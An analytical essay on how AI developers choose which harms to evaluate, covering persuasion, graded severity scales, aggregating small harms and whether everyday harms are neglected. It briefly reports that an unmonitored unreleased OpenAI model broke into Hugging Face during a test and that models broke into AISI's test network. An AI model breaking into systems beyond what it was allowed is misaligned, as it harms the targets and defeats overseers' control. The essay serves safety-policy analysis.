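Persuasion meets OpenAI's "plausible" and "net new" criteria fairly easily, since "plausible" requires only an identifiable pathway to harm and "net new" includes lower cost and greater scale. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. This shows that chatbots can persuade people and that their persuasion can be beneficial.

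OpenAI probably excluded persuasion on grounds of severity, because the sentence that excludes it also refers to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But if only direct deaths and damage counted, AI self-improvement would be hard to include too. OpenAI's concern there is that new capabilities and risks would emerge faster than people could oversee them, which would kill people only through later events. If the definition is read loosely enough to include self-improvement, it also includes persuasion.

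Difficulty of measurement is a better reason for the exclusion. An AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended OpenAI's decision partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers might show that a model changes opinions, but the results might not closely track its potential to cause thousands of deaths. Yet OpenAI created the research categories for risks that need more work on measurement. It put nuclear and radiological capabilities there, even though it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It left persuasion out of these categories as well, so difficulty of measurement cannot be the whole explanation.

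Persuasion does not meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion if society can correct manipulation in time. OpenAI seems to assume that it can when it writes that many of the challenges require solutions "at a systemic or societal level". But that statement is about who should act, which is not one of the five criteria. Biological attacks also need a response from society, and OpenAI's plans for the most dangerous biological capabilities include contributing to pandemic preparedness.

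The exclusion is therefore defensible on a strict reading of "measurable" and an optimistic reading of "irremediable", but the criteria do not require it. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the exclusion was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. This is a good objection if people can correct manipulation by today's models but might not be able to correct manipulation by much stronger ones. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children. Her objection is to the threshold of thousands of people, which harm to one child cannot meet, however severe it is.

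### Other ways to draw the line

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice five months later, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation. The level applies to models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior substantially in high-stakes contexts, where this misuse would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale." This wording combines uplift, probability and severity into one quantity, whereas OpenAI has separate conditions for uplift and severity and none for probability. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower levels in some domains to identify less extreme risks sooner, so a risk that misses the higher level can still get some attention.

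Developers can use the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code follows the Act's definition of a systemic risk, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Code also lists characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, including speed, cascading effects and difficulty of reversal, but a risk need not have all of these, so a slow or correctable harm can qualify. Harmful manipulation is one of the risks the Code names.

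OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Code and Californian law, accordingly covers harmful manipulation. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than in the Preparedness Framework. However, including a harm does not guarantee that it gets much evaluation effort. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It defines three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

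### Graded methods

A developer can also grade harms without excluding any. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a framework with five dimensions of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. Anthropic's staff consider the likelihood and scale of misuse when they write policies and decide how to enforce them. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models* lists other considerations, including how long an effect lasts, how much the technology contributes to it and whether it is reversible. Uplift and irreversibility thus raise a harm's priority but are not required.

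Anthropic's framework clearly covers persuasion, as a harm to society and to individual autonomy. But Anthropic describes the framework as a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system, and it has no published weights. Two evaluators could use it and reach different priorities, and an outsider could not tell which was wrong. With OpenAI's criteria, an outsider can at least argue about a particular condition.

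Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a more explicit scale that OpenAI uses for individual replies. An AI model grades each reply by combining the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood:

| Grade | Rough description |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Worst-case severity is low, or harm is extremely unlikely |
| Low | Worst-case severity is moderate, but likelihood is low |
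| Moderate | Worst-case severity is moderate, with a non-trivial likelihood |
| High | Worst-case severity is high, or moderate or severe harm is highly likely |

These grades show differences that a pass rate would hide. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of the unsafe replies from OpenAI's older o3 model were graded moderate or high, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. But the grade descriptions overlap for rare catastrophes. A reply that is extremely unlikely to cause harm but could kill a million people fits both "negligible" and "high", so the grader has to decide whether to give more weight to likelihood or severity.

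Yuan and colleagues also show how a developer can combine grading with a strict condition. In training, they multiply a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. Greater helpfulness can offset a minor breach of the safety rules, but a severe breach scores 0 for safety, so the product is 0 however helpful the response is. An evaluator could treat harm categories similarly, applying a strict condition only to failings that nothing should offset.

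### The harms left off the list

The main argument for strict conditions is that they keep the list of categories short enough for each to get serious attention. OpenAI writes that it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude". The measures for such risks can be expensive. After concluding that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, OpenAI began to monitor all use of the model with tools, and it estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A developer could hardly take measures on this scale for dozens of categories.

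Other teams can also test for harms that are not on the list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* focuses on catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Before releasing a model, Anthropic also tests for political bias and for bad replies about self-harm and child exploitation. When it tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people send spam, so before launch it added ways to detect this and to disable the tool for suspicious accounts. OpenAI likewise tests replies to people in distress as part of its standard tests, although it does not track them under the Preparedness Framework.

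But when a framework leaves a category of harm to other policies, those policies do not always involve testing for it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves persuasion to the company's rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. These measures may reduce harm, but they do not establish how persuasive a model is before people start using it. They also do not require OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model with a dangerous level of ability, which is the main consequence of tracking a category. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue more generally that choices about what to name and measure affect which harms developers prioritize and which they defer.

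Developers' short lists can also differ. As of July 2026, the thresholds in Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. They did not cover cyberattacks, which OpenAI tracks. Anthropic assesses cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under a separate compliance framework. A harm's absence from one developer's list is therefore weak evidence that the harm is unimportant.

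Strict selection is especially harmful when someone misjudges a case. OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. One of its unreleased models then broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring this model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Under a graded rule, the model might still have had some monitoring, though less than the systems considered most dangerous.

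Whether other teams can make up for an exclusion also depends on their budgets, which the criteria for a list do not set. In the invented example, with k at 0.1 for bad replies and 1 for biological weapons, suppose one team works on catastrophes and another on everything else. If the catastrophe team has one of the ten units of effort and the other team has nine, they avert about 657 deaths a year, almost the best possible result. With the budgets swapped, they avert about 195. The criteria are the same in both cases, so a developer that adopts them still has to decide how much effort to put into the harms they exclude.

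## The objection that everyday harms add up

Many researchers in AI ethics argue that most of the evaluation effort should go to the harms missing from developers' lists of catastrophic risks. They made this case prominently in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the four researchers who wrote the paper responded on 31 March.

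*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the Distributed AI Research Institute's website, says that the harms from AI are "real and present" and follow from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy it. It calls for regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. Margaret Mitchell, one of its four authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have."

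Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, in Scientific American, lists harms including wrongful arrests, fake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by management software, and traumatic, low-paid data labeling. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that society should put known harms ahead of improbable ones, as it does when it spends more on clean energy than on deflecting asteroids.

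### The premises

These texts differ in detail, but their shared argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyday harms are certain and already happening.
2. Added together, they are very large.
3. They fall mostly on people with little power.
4. Everyday harms therefore deserve more of the effort than they get.

Everyday harms do not take priority just because they are certain, since expected harm already accounts for certainty. Certainty matters more if catastrophes have negligible probabilities, but the texts support that premise only for some catastrophes. Richards and colleagues call human extinction caused by a superintelligent AI extremely unlikely, yet they accept that people could misuse less capable systems to kill on a massive scale. Their argument therefore does not apply to AI assistance with biological weapons.

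Hanna and Bender also relied on the claim that language models cannot reason, which is hard to defend now that models have broken into AISI's well-protected test network. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recommended spending most effort on urgent harms, partly because of a judgement that AI agents were nowhere near doing research at the level of a human technician, which is also out of date.

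A newer version of the argument applies whether or not AI is weak. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that people underestimate harms that build up through repeated use, because no single event draws attention to them, their causes are hard to separate, and they take a long time to measure. An assistant might harm a user by repeatedly agreeing that other people cannot be trusted, even if no single reply is unacceptable. Li and colleagues conclude that low visibility is no reason to take a harm less seriously, but they do not rank such harms above catastrophes.

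### Many people at small risk

The claim that everyday harms have a very large total is plausible, but neither Hanna and Bender nor Richards and colleagues estimate it. The best support for it comes from medicine. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, showed that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. His example was Down's syndrome, which is much more common among the children of older mothers:

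| Mother's age | Share of all cases | Share of all births | Cases per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 51% | 78% | 0.7 |
| 30–34 | 20% | 16% | 1.3 |
| 35–39 | 16% | 5% | 3.7 |
| 40–44 | 11% | 0.95% | 13.1 |
| 45 and over | 2% | 0.05% | 34.6 |

The oldest mothers face about 50 times the risk of the youngest, but the youngest have about half of all affected children. Rose described what he called the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part.

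The same can happen with a chatbot. Suppose it has a billion users and raises the yearly risk of suicide by one in 10,000 for a million vulnerable users and by one in a million for everyone else. That would cause 100 additional deaths a year among the vulnerable users and 999 among everyone else. An evaluator who tested only conversations with vulnerable users would miss about nine tenths of the deaths.

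This result depends on how concentrated the risk is. If the added risk for vulnerable users were one in 500, they would account for 2,000 of about 3,000 deaths. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues found in *How many future dementia cases would be missed* that most dementia cases over 29 years came from people at normal risk. But *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that focusing on high-risk people can be more efficient when a disease mostly affects them. Nobody knows which of these patterns harm from chatbots follows.

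A small increase in suicides would also be very hard to detect. If one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year anyway, a one-year trial would need about 1.6 billion people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of one in a million. Comparing users with one another would not help much if nearly everyone used chatbots. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies of individuals would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

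The average effect could also be close to zero or beneficial, and multiplying an assumed harm by a billion users does not show that the harm exists. Li and colleagues cite a study in which social media use was associated with better well-being in some adolescents, worse well-being in others and no change in the rest.

Safeguards that affect every user raise the same problem. Rose describes a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although only about one person in 1,000 had a fatal complication each year. A developer that changes a chatbot's replies for everyone to prevent a rare harm could similarly cause more harm than it prevents without noticing.

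### The value of one small harm

Rose's table counts cases of a single condition, so it shows that small risks of a serious harm can add up, but not that mild harms add up to something as bad as deaths. To compare mild harms with deaths, an evaluator has to decide how bad one mild harm is.

Suppose the chatbot wastes one hour of each user's time a year, and that a death costs the victim 40 years, or about 350,000 hours. The total then depends on how bad a wasted hour is compared with losing an hour of life:

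| Badness of a wasted hour, relative to an hour of life lost | Equivalent deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2,850 |
| One tenth | 285 |
| One hundredth | 29 |
| One thousandth | 3 |

In the invented example, help with biological weapons causes 100 expected deaths a year. Wasted time would outrank it if wasting an hour were more than 3.5% as bad as losing an hour of life to death. Few people could say with confidence whether the right figure is 1% or 10%, so the ranking depends on a number as hard to defend as the probability of an attack.

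Most of the harms that Hanna and Bender list are much more serious than a wasted hour, which makes the comparison easier. If a month of wrongful imprisonment is as bad as losing a month of life, 48,000 such months are as bad as 100 deaths. The main uncertainty is then the number of victims, which researchers can investigate. The argument from everyday harms is more convincing for serious harms to identifiable people than for tiny harms to everyone.

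### Whether small harms can be added

Some philosophers deny that mild harms to different people add up to anything worse. Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, wrote that many people's minor headaches do "not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine." If he could save either one stranger or five others, Taurek would toss a coin to give each person an equal chance of being saved. When someone says that five deaths are worse than one, he asks for whom they are worse, since each person loses only one life.

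In one of his supporting arguments, Taurek held that a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, and that a third party who could help has no stricter duty than the man does. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Derek Parfit (1978) questions the second claim, because the man may have a special permission to protect his own arm that an outsider lacks. Evaluators are usually outsiders in this sense. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* allows a coin toss between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 people, but only because the fairness of equal chances can outweigh one additional life.

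Taurek's view would not help the defenders of catastrophe testing either. If the number of people harmed never matters, the deaths of a million people give an evaluator no more reason to act than the death of one.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains a narrower objection to adding harms together. A technician is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint comparable to his. On this view, a billion wasted hours could never outweigh a death.

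Norcross, in *Comparing Harms*, defends the opposite view, that enough headaches can outweigh a life. He points out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people do not think society must give up the convenience of driving faster. He also argues that one death seems less bad than a large number of slightly lesser injuries, each set of injuries less bad than a larger number of still milder ones, and so on down to headaches. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that they can be chained together, and the same is true of Wilkinson's argument about small probabilities.

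A complete ban on such trade-offs would also be unworkable. Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that it would rule out practically all action, because ordinary conduct puts other people at some risk of serious harm. Under such a ban, a developer could not release any chatbot that might contribute to a death, even if millions of people benefited a little.

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) proposes a compromise in which harms to different people are added together only if each is serious enough to be relevant to the gravest harm on the other side. Saving many people from being permanently bedridden can then outweigh saving one life, but preventing very minor harms cannot, however many there are. *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2017) treats a harm as relevant if one could sympathize with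 a person who put relief from their own harm ahead of the other person's need.

Under this rule, long wrongful imprisonment or severe depression could plausibly count against deaths, while a wasted hour could not. A harm one hundredth as bad as death that affects a million people would equal 10,000 deaths if it is relevant. A harm one millionth as bad as death that affects a billion people would not count at all, although simple addition makes it equal to 1,000 deaths.

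Mann defends the compromise in *The relevance view* against Patrick Tomlin's argument that it leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose many broken fingers outweigh one lost leg, and a lost leg is relevant to a death but a broken finger is not. A rescuer should then save the fingers rather than the leg. But if one life is also at stake on each side, the fingers no longer count, and the rescuer should switch to the side with the leg, even though the same change was made to both sides. Evaluators could easily face this problem, because most harm categories include some deaths.

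If small harms should not be added together, the objection from everyday harms is weaker, at least for the mildest ones. If harms can be added without limit, the matter is still not settled, because supporters of the objection can count ever more trivial annoyances and critics can count the people who would never be born after an extinction.

The limits are also harder to apply to risks than to harms that are certain. Lazar observes in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that in a single choice, preventing enough headaches seems more important than removing a very small risk of death. But if people make such choices often enough, somebody will die. If each choice carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, a million choices have a 63% chance of causing at least one. A chatbot has billions of conversations, so an evaluator who judges each conversation separately may reach a different answer from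 one who judges a whole year of them together.

### Who bears the harm

The claim that everyday harms fall on people with little power is about fairness, and adding up harms doesn't show how fairly they are distributed. Two categories can cause the same number of deaths even if one burdens people who are already poor or ill and the other burdens everyone equally. Hanna and Bender emphasize harms to poor families, to Black and Indigenous families and to badly paid workers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (*Views on AI aren't binary*, 2023) connect this concern with prioritarian and egalitarian values, which give special importance to people who are worse off. They connect work on extreme risks with the utilitarian aim of protecting the greatest number, but warn that many researchers fit neither stereotype.

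Catastrophes can be unfair too, since an epidemic, for example, would probably kill more people where hospitals are scarce. The argument from fairness therefore does not automatically favor everyday harms, and it requires evidence about who would suffer from each kind of harm.

One way to include fairness is to give harms to the worst-off a higher weight:

weighted harm = w × harm to the worst-off + harm to everyone else

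In the invented example, if monitoring leads to a fix for bad replies within a month, testing before release can prevent at most 83 deaths from bad replies and 100 from biological weapons. Suppose all 83 people, but only 20 of the 100, are among the worst-off. If deaths among the worst-off are weighted by w = 1.5, the totals become about 125 and 110, and bad replies rank first, as they do for any weight above about 1.27. Someone still has to choose the weight. Measuring severity by what people would pay to avoid a harm would instead give less weight to harms to poor people, because they can pay less.

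Another approach gives priority to the people at greatest risk. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) describes Rose's paradox as a conflict between this principle and saving the greater number. John examines a theory that judges policies by each person's prospects in advance, but he doubts that it can match all moral intuitions.

In the invented example, such a theory strongly favors people in distress. If each of the 10 million conversations is with a different person, each person faces a one in 10,000 risk of death from a bad reply. The average person in the world faces only a one in 80 million risk a year of dying in a biological attack. The first risk is 8,000 times as high, although bad replies cause only ten times as many expected deaths. But this method can make a disaster look minor just because nobody knows in advance whom it will kill.

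A third way is to set minimum standards that apply regardless of the total harm. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* calls for rights-based regulation and suggests the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a starting point. An evaluator could similarly reserve some effort for harms to a small or powerless group.

Such a reserve can increase the total number of deaths. Suppose a third category causes five expected deaths a year among speakers of a minority language, and one unit of testing would avert about three of them (k = 1). Even that first unit would avert more deaths in either of the other two categories, so the rule of equal returns assigns the third category no effort. Reserving one of the ten units for it would avert those three deaths but lead to about 42 more elsewhere. A smaller reserve or a test that takes less effort would be easier to defend. For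 example, repeating existing safety tests in more languages may take little effort, and Gaikwad's results suggest that it can reveal failures that tests in English miss.

### Gradual harms that end in catastrophe

The objection has so far treated everyday harms and catastrophes as separate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that everyday harms can lead to catastrophe. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

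Her scenario is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has eroded trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments occupied with crises at home cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each of the earlier problems might have been manageable alone, but together they prevent recovery.

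The mechanism is easy to express with invented numbers. If a severe shock has a 1% chance of occurring each year and one shock in 1,000 leads to collapse, the yearly probability of collapse is 1 in 100,000. If everyday harms weaken society so that one shock in 100 leads to collapse, the probability rises to 1 in 10,000, although the shocks are no more frequent. An evaluator would then have to add a second term for each everyday harm:

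total expected harm = direct harm + increase in the probability of collapse × severity of collapse

If a collapse would kill a billion people, raising its yearly probability by one in a million adds 1,000 expected deaths, the same number that bad replies cause directly in the invented example.

Other researchers have developed similar ideas. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems replace them. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's argument to treat declining shared prosperity and impaired learning as safety problems, because they could polarize and destabilize societies.

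Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic shows that shocks travel quickly, but it did not cause an irreversible collapse, so it is weak evidence that such shocks would lead to one. The second objection is that accumulating harms are too complex to predict. She replies that acknowledging the complexity is an advantage and that researchers should monitor for early warning signs. This is a reasonable research program, but it does not yet give evaluators a probability of collapse.

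Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens problems but none that counteracts them. People who lose their jobs or their privacy may organize, vote or go on strike, and governments may change course. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but her scenario contains little effective opposition. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that harms would build up smoothly, but a weaker reason to think the danger is small, since he also expects serious social conflict, which could cause sudden disruption.

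The accumulative argument is also open to the criticism that the AI-ethics side makes of extinction scenarios. If everyday harms matter mainly because they might raise the probability of collapse by one in a million, their priority depends on multiplying an enormous loss by a tiny probability that nobody can measure. Richards and colleagues reject this kind of reasoning as a version of Pascal's wager. The direct harms to people who lose a home, a job or their freedom matter whether or not they make collapse more likely.

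If Kasirzadeh is right, some tests would be useful to both sides. The collapse in her scenario begins with a cyberattack, so testing models' hacking abilities might help prevent it, and work on fraud, fakes and discrimination might help a society recover from a successful attack.

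## Whether everyday harms are in fact neglected

The objection that everyday harms add up includes the factual claim that these harms get less effort than they should. By the rule of equal returns, a harm category gets too little effort if moving effort to it from other categories would avert more harm. Nobody has measured this for AI evaluation. Researchers have instead counted published results, benchmark questions and papers, which are rough signs of effort.

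The answer also depends on whose effort one counts. Developers test models before release, academics write benchmarks that anyone can run, and developers' product teams work on problems that appear after release. These efforts have different budgets and motives, so one can neglect a harm that another gives plenty of attention.

### What developers report at release

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on seven kinds of social impact. A score of 0 means no mention, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to interpret the results. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

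The developers' figure seems to include what they published after release. Weighting the study's quarterly scores by the number of models gives an average of about 0.56 for the release reports alone. The table shows the same calculation for each category.

| Category | Average score in release reports | Release reports with nothing | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | 67% | 465 |
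| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.72 | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labelers and moderators | 0.12 | 92% | 0 |

The gap between developers and outsiders comes partly from the method. A release report scores 0 for every category it omits, whereas a third-party study is included only if it covers a category and was peer-reviewed. Release reports averaged about 1.7 in the categories they did cover, so developers differ from outsiders more in how often they report on these harms than in how thoroughly.

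Reporting has also declined. Between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025, the average score fell from about 1.7 to 0.2 for environmental costs and from 0.9 to 0.6 for bias. Part of the decline could reflect a change in which companies released models, but Reuel and colleagues found declines within companies too. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only mentioned them vaguely for its latest release. The bias score rebounded to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest level since early 2023, though only 11 models appeared in that quarter.

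Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and another said that companies leave out environmental costs to avoid looking bad. A company that downplays a subject in public may still test for it, so low scores are better evidence of missing information than of missing tests. Outsiders cannot supply the missing information about data labelers' working conditions, because only the developer has it.

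The study cannot show that catastrophes get more attention than everyday harms. Reuel and colleagues left out the evaluations that developers conduct with bodies such as AISI, because those concern other fields, such as biosecurity. Developers might report just as little about weapons as they do about everyday harms.

### Questions in public benchmarks

Public benchmarks contain far more questions about everyday faults than about catastrophic abilities. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that developers should consider under the EU's Code of Practice. They used an AI model to sort the questions after its labels agreed well with experts' labels on a sample of 597. A question could count towards several categories.

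| What the question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber abilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
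| Automated AI research | 0 |

By these figures, benchmarks contain more than 3,000 questions about bias for every one about weapons of mass destruction. Prandi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks dangerously neglect the abilities behind the most severe risks, which is nearly the opposite of what AI ethics researchers complain about.

The choice of benchmarks accounts for much of this result. Four of the six test general knowledge or reasoning, one tests truthfulness, and one, BBQ, tests bias. BBQ supplies about 54,000 of the bias questions, and the other benchmarks supply about 1,600. Most of the questions in the largest category come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because the study treats a wrong answer to a factual question as something the model made up. Prandi and colleagues list a biosecurity test, SecureBio, among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but did not include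 it in their count.

The number of questions is also a poor measure of effort. The eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices must have cost far more than many benchmarks, yet it would add nothing to this table. The count does show that the standard benchmarks have plenty of questions for testing a model for bias, but researchers who want to test whether a model can evade oversight have to look elsewhere.

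Even a category with many test questions can miss the people most at risk. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked three leading models for advice on health and money and had another model grade the safety of the replies from 1 to 7. The grader gave the replies about 5 when it knew nothing about the user, but gave the same replies about 3 when it knew that the user was highly vulnerable, for example poor, isolated and chronically ill. The gap remained when the prompts included details that users said they would probably mention. Nobody checked the grades systematically against those of human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But advice that is safe for most people can still be dangerous for some, and a benchmark written for an average user will not detect this.

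### What safety papers cover

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five large AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and found that 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas of risk in everyday use, and divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

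| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Errors and made-up facts | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Strauss and colleagues report that these eight areas make up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Those are shares of all papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The eight areas make up roughly a sixth of safety papers, based on the study's figures for the share of papers in each area that count as safety research.

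Company research concentrates instead on testing and on alignment (making models behave as people intend). Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives and to the influence of people worried about existential risk. The commercial incentives are easy to see, but the paper counts are weak evidence of that influence, because alignment research includes making a chatbot helpful and harmless in ordinary use, and the study doesn't separately count papers on weapons or loss of control. Companies have also begun to keep more of their research internal, so published papers may be a less reliable guide to what their staff work on.

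The counts do agree with those of Reuel and colleagues that company papers on bias have become scarce and that most published work on it now comes from universities. Bias benchmarks nevertheless contain tens of thousands of questions. None of the three studies covers models released in 2026.

### The distraction argument

Critics often say that worrying about catastrophe leads people to neglect everyday harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs this "distraction argument" from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. The argument's first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies direct those debates towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. The second is that if such talk has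 these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues ask of each effect whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both that growth and the worry about existential risk. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but they are in other industries too, and there they have usually played risks down. Companies still respond to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did in 2024 when it took an image generator offline for producing biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

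Swoboda and colleagues cite California's governor as an example of a politician who has not neglected everyday harms. In 2024 he signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. California has since passed a law on severe risks, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026 partly to comply with it. This weakens the example, but a law on catastrophes does not prove that legislators would otherwise have passed one on discrimination.

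Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but concede that some trade-offs may exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider useless. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, but readers can check the reasoning without trusting the author. The paper is right on its main point, that critics have to show that one concern reduces the other and seldom do.

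The paper is less convincing when it replies that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, because that depends on whether the budget grows. If a developer has ten units of evaluation effort and moves three of them to catastrophes, other harms lose three. They lose nothing if concern about catastrophes persuades the developer to add three units instead. The distraction argument depends on which of these happens, and neither side has the figures to settle it.

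### Experiments on public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the argument on 10,800 people in three survey experiments in 2024, two in the United States and one in both the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated various outcomes, including on how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were and how much impact they would have.

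Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophes regardless of which headlines they had read. In the first experiment, the existential headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points.

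One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment, so chance is a plausible explanation.

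The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people indifferent to bias or job losses. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a later study that tested messages on 1,063 respondents, also found that public concern rises when messages describe harms close to people's lives, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

But people's opinions about risks don't show how limited effort is divided among them. A respondent can give both kinds of risk the highest rating, whereas a biologist who spends a week testing whether a model helps with weapons can't spend that week on something else. The people who divide evaluation effort are also a small group who have thought about these risks for years, and five headlines would hardly change their priorities. Attention to one kind of risk could distract them from the other even if it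 didn't distract the public.

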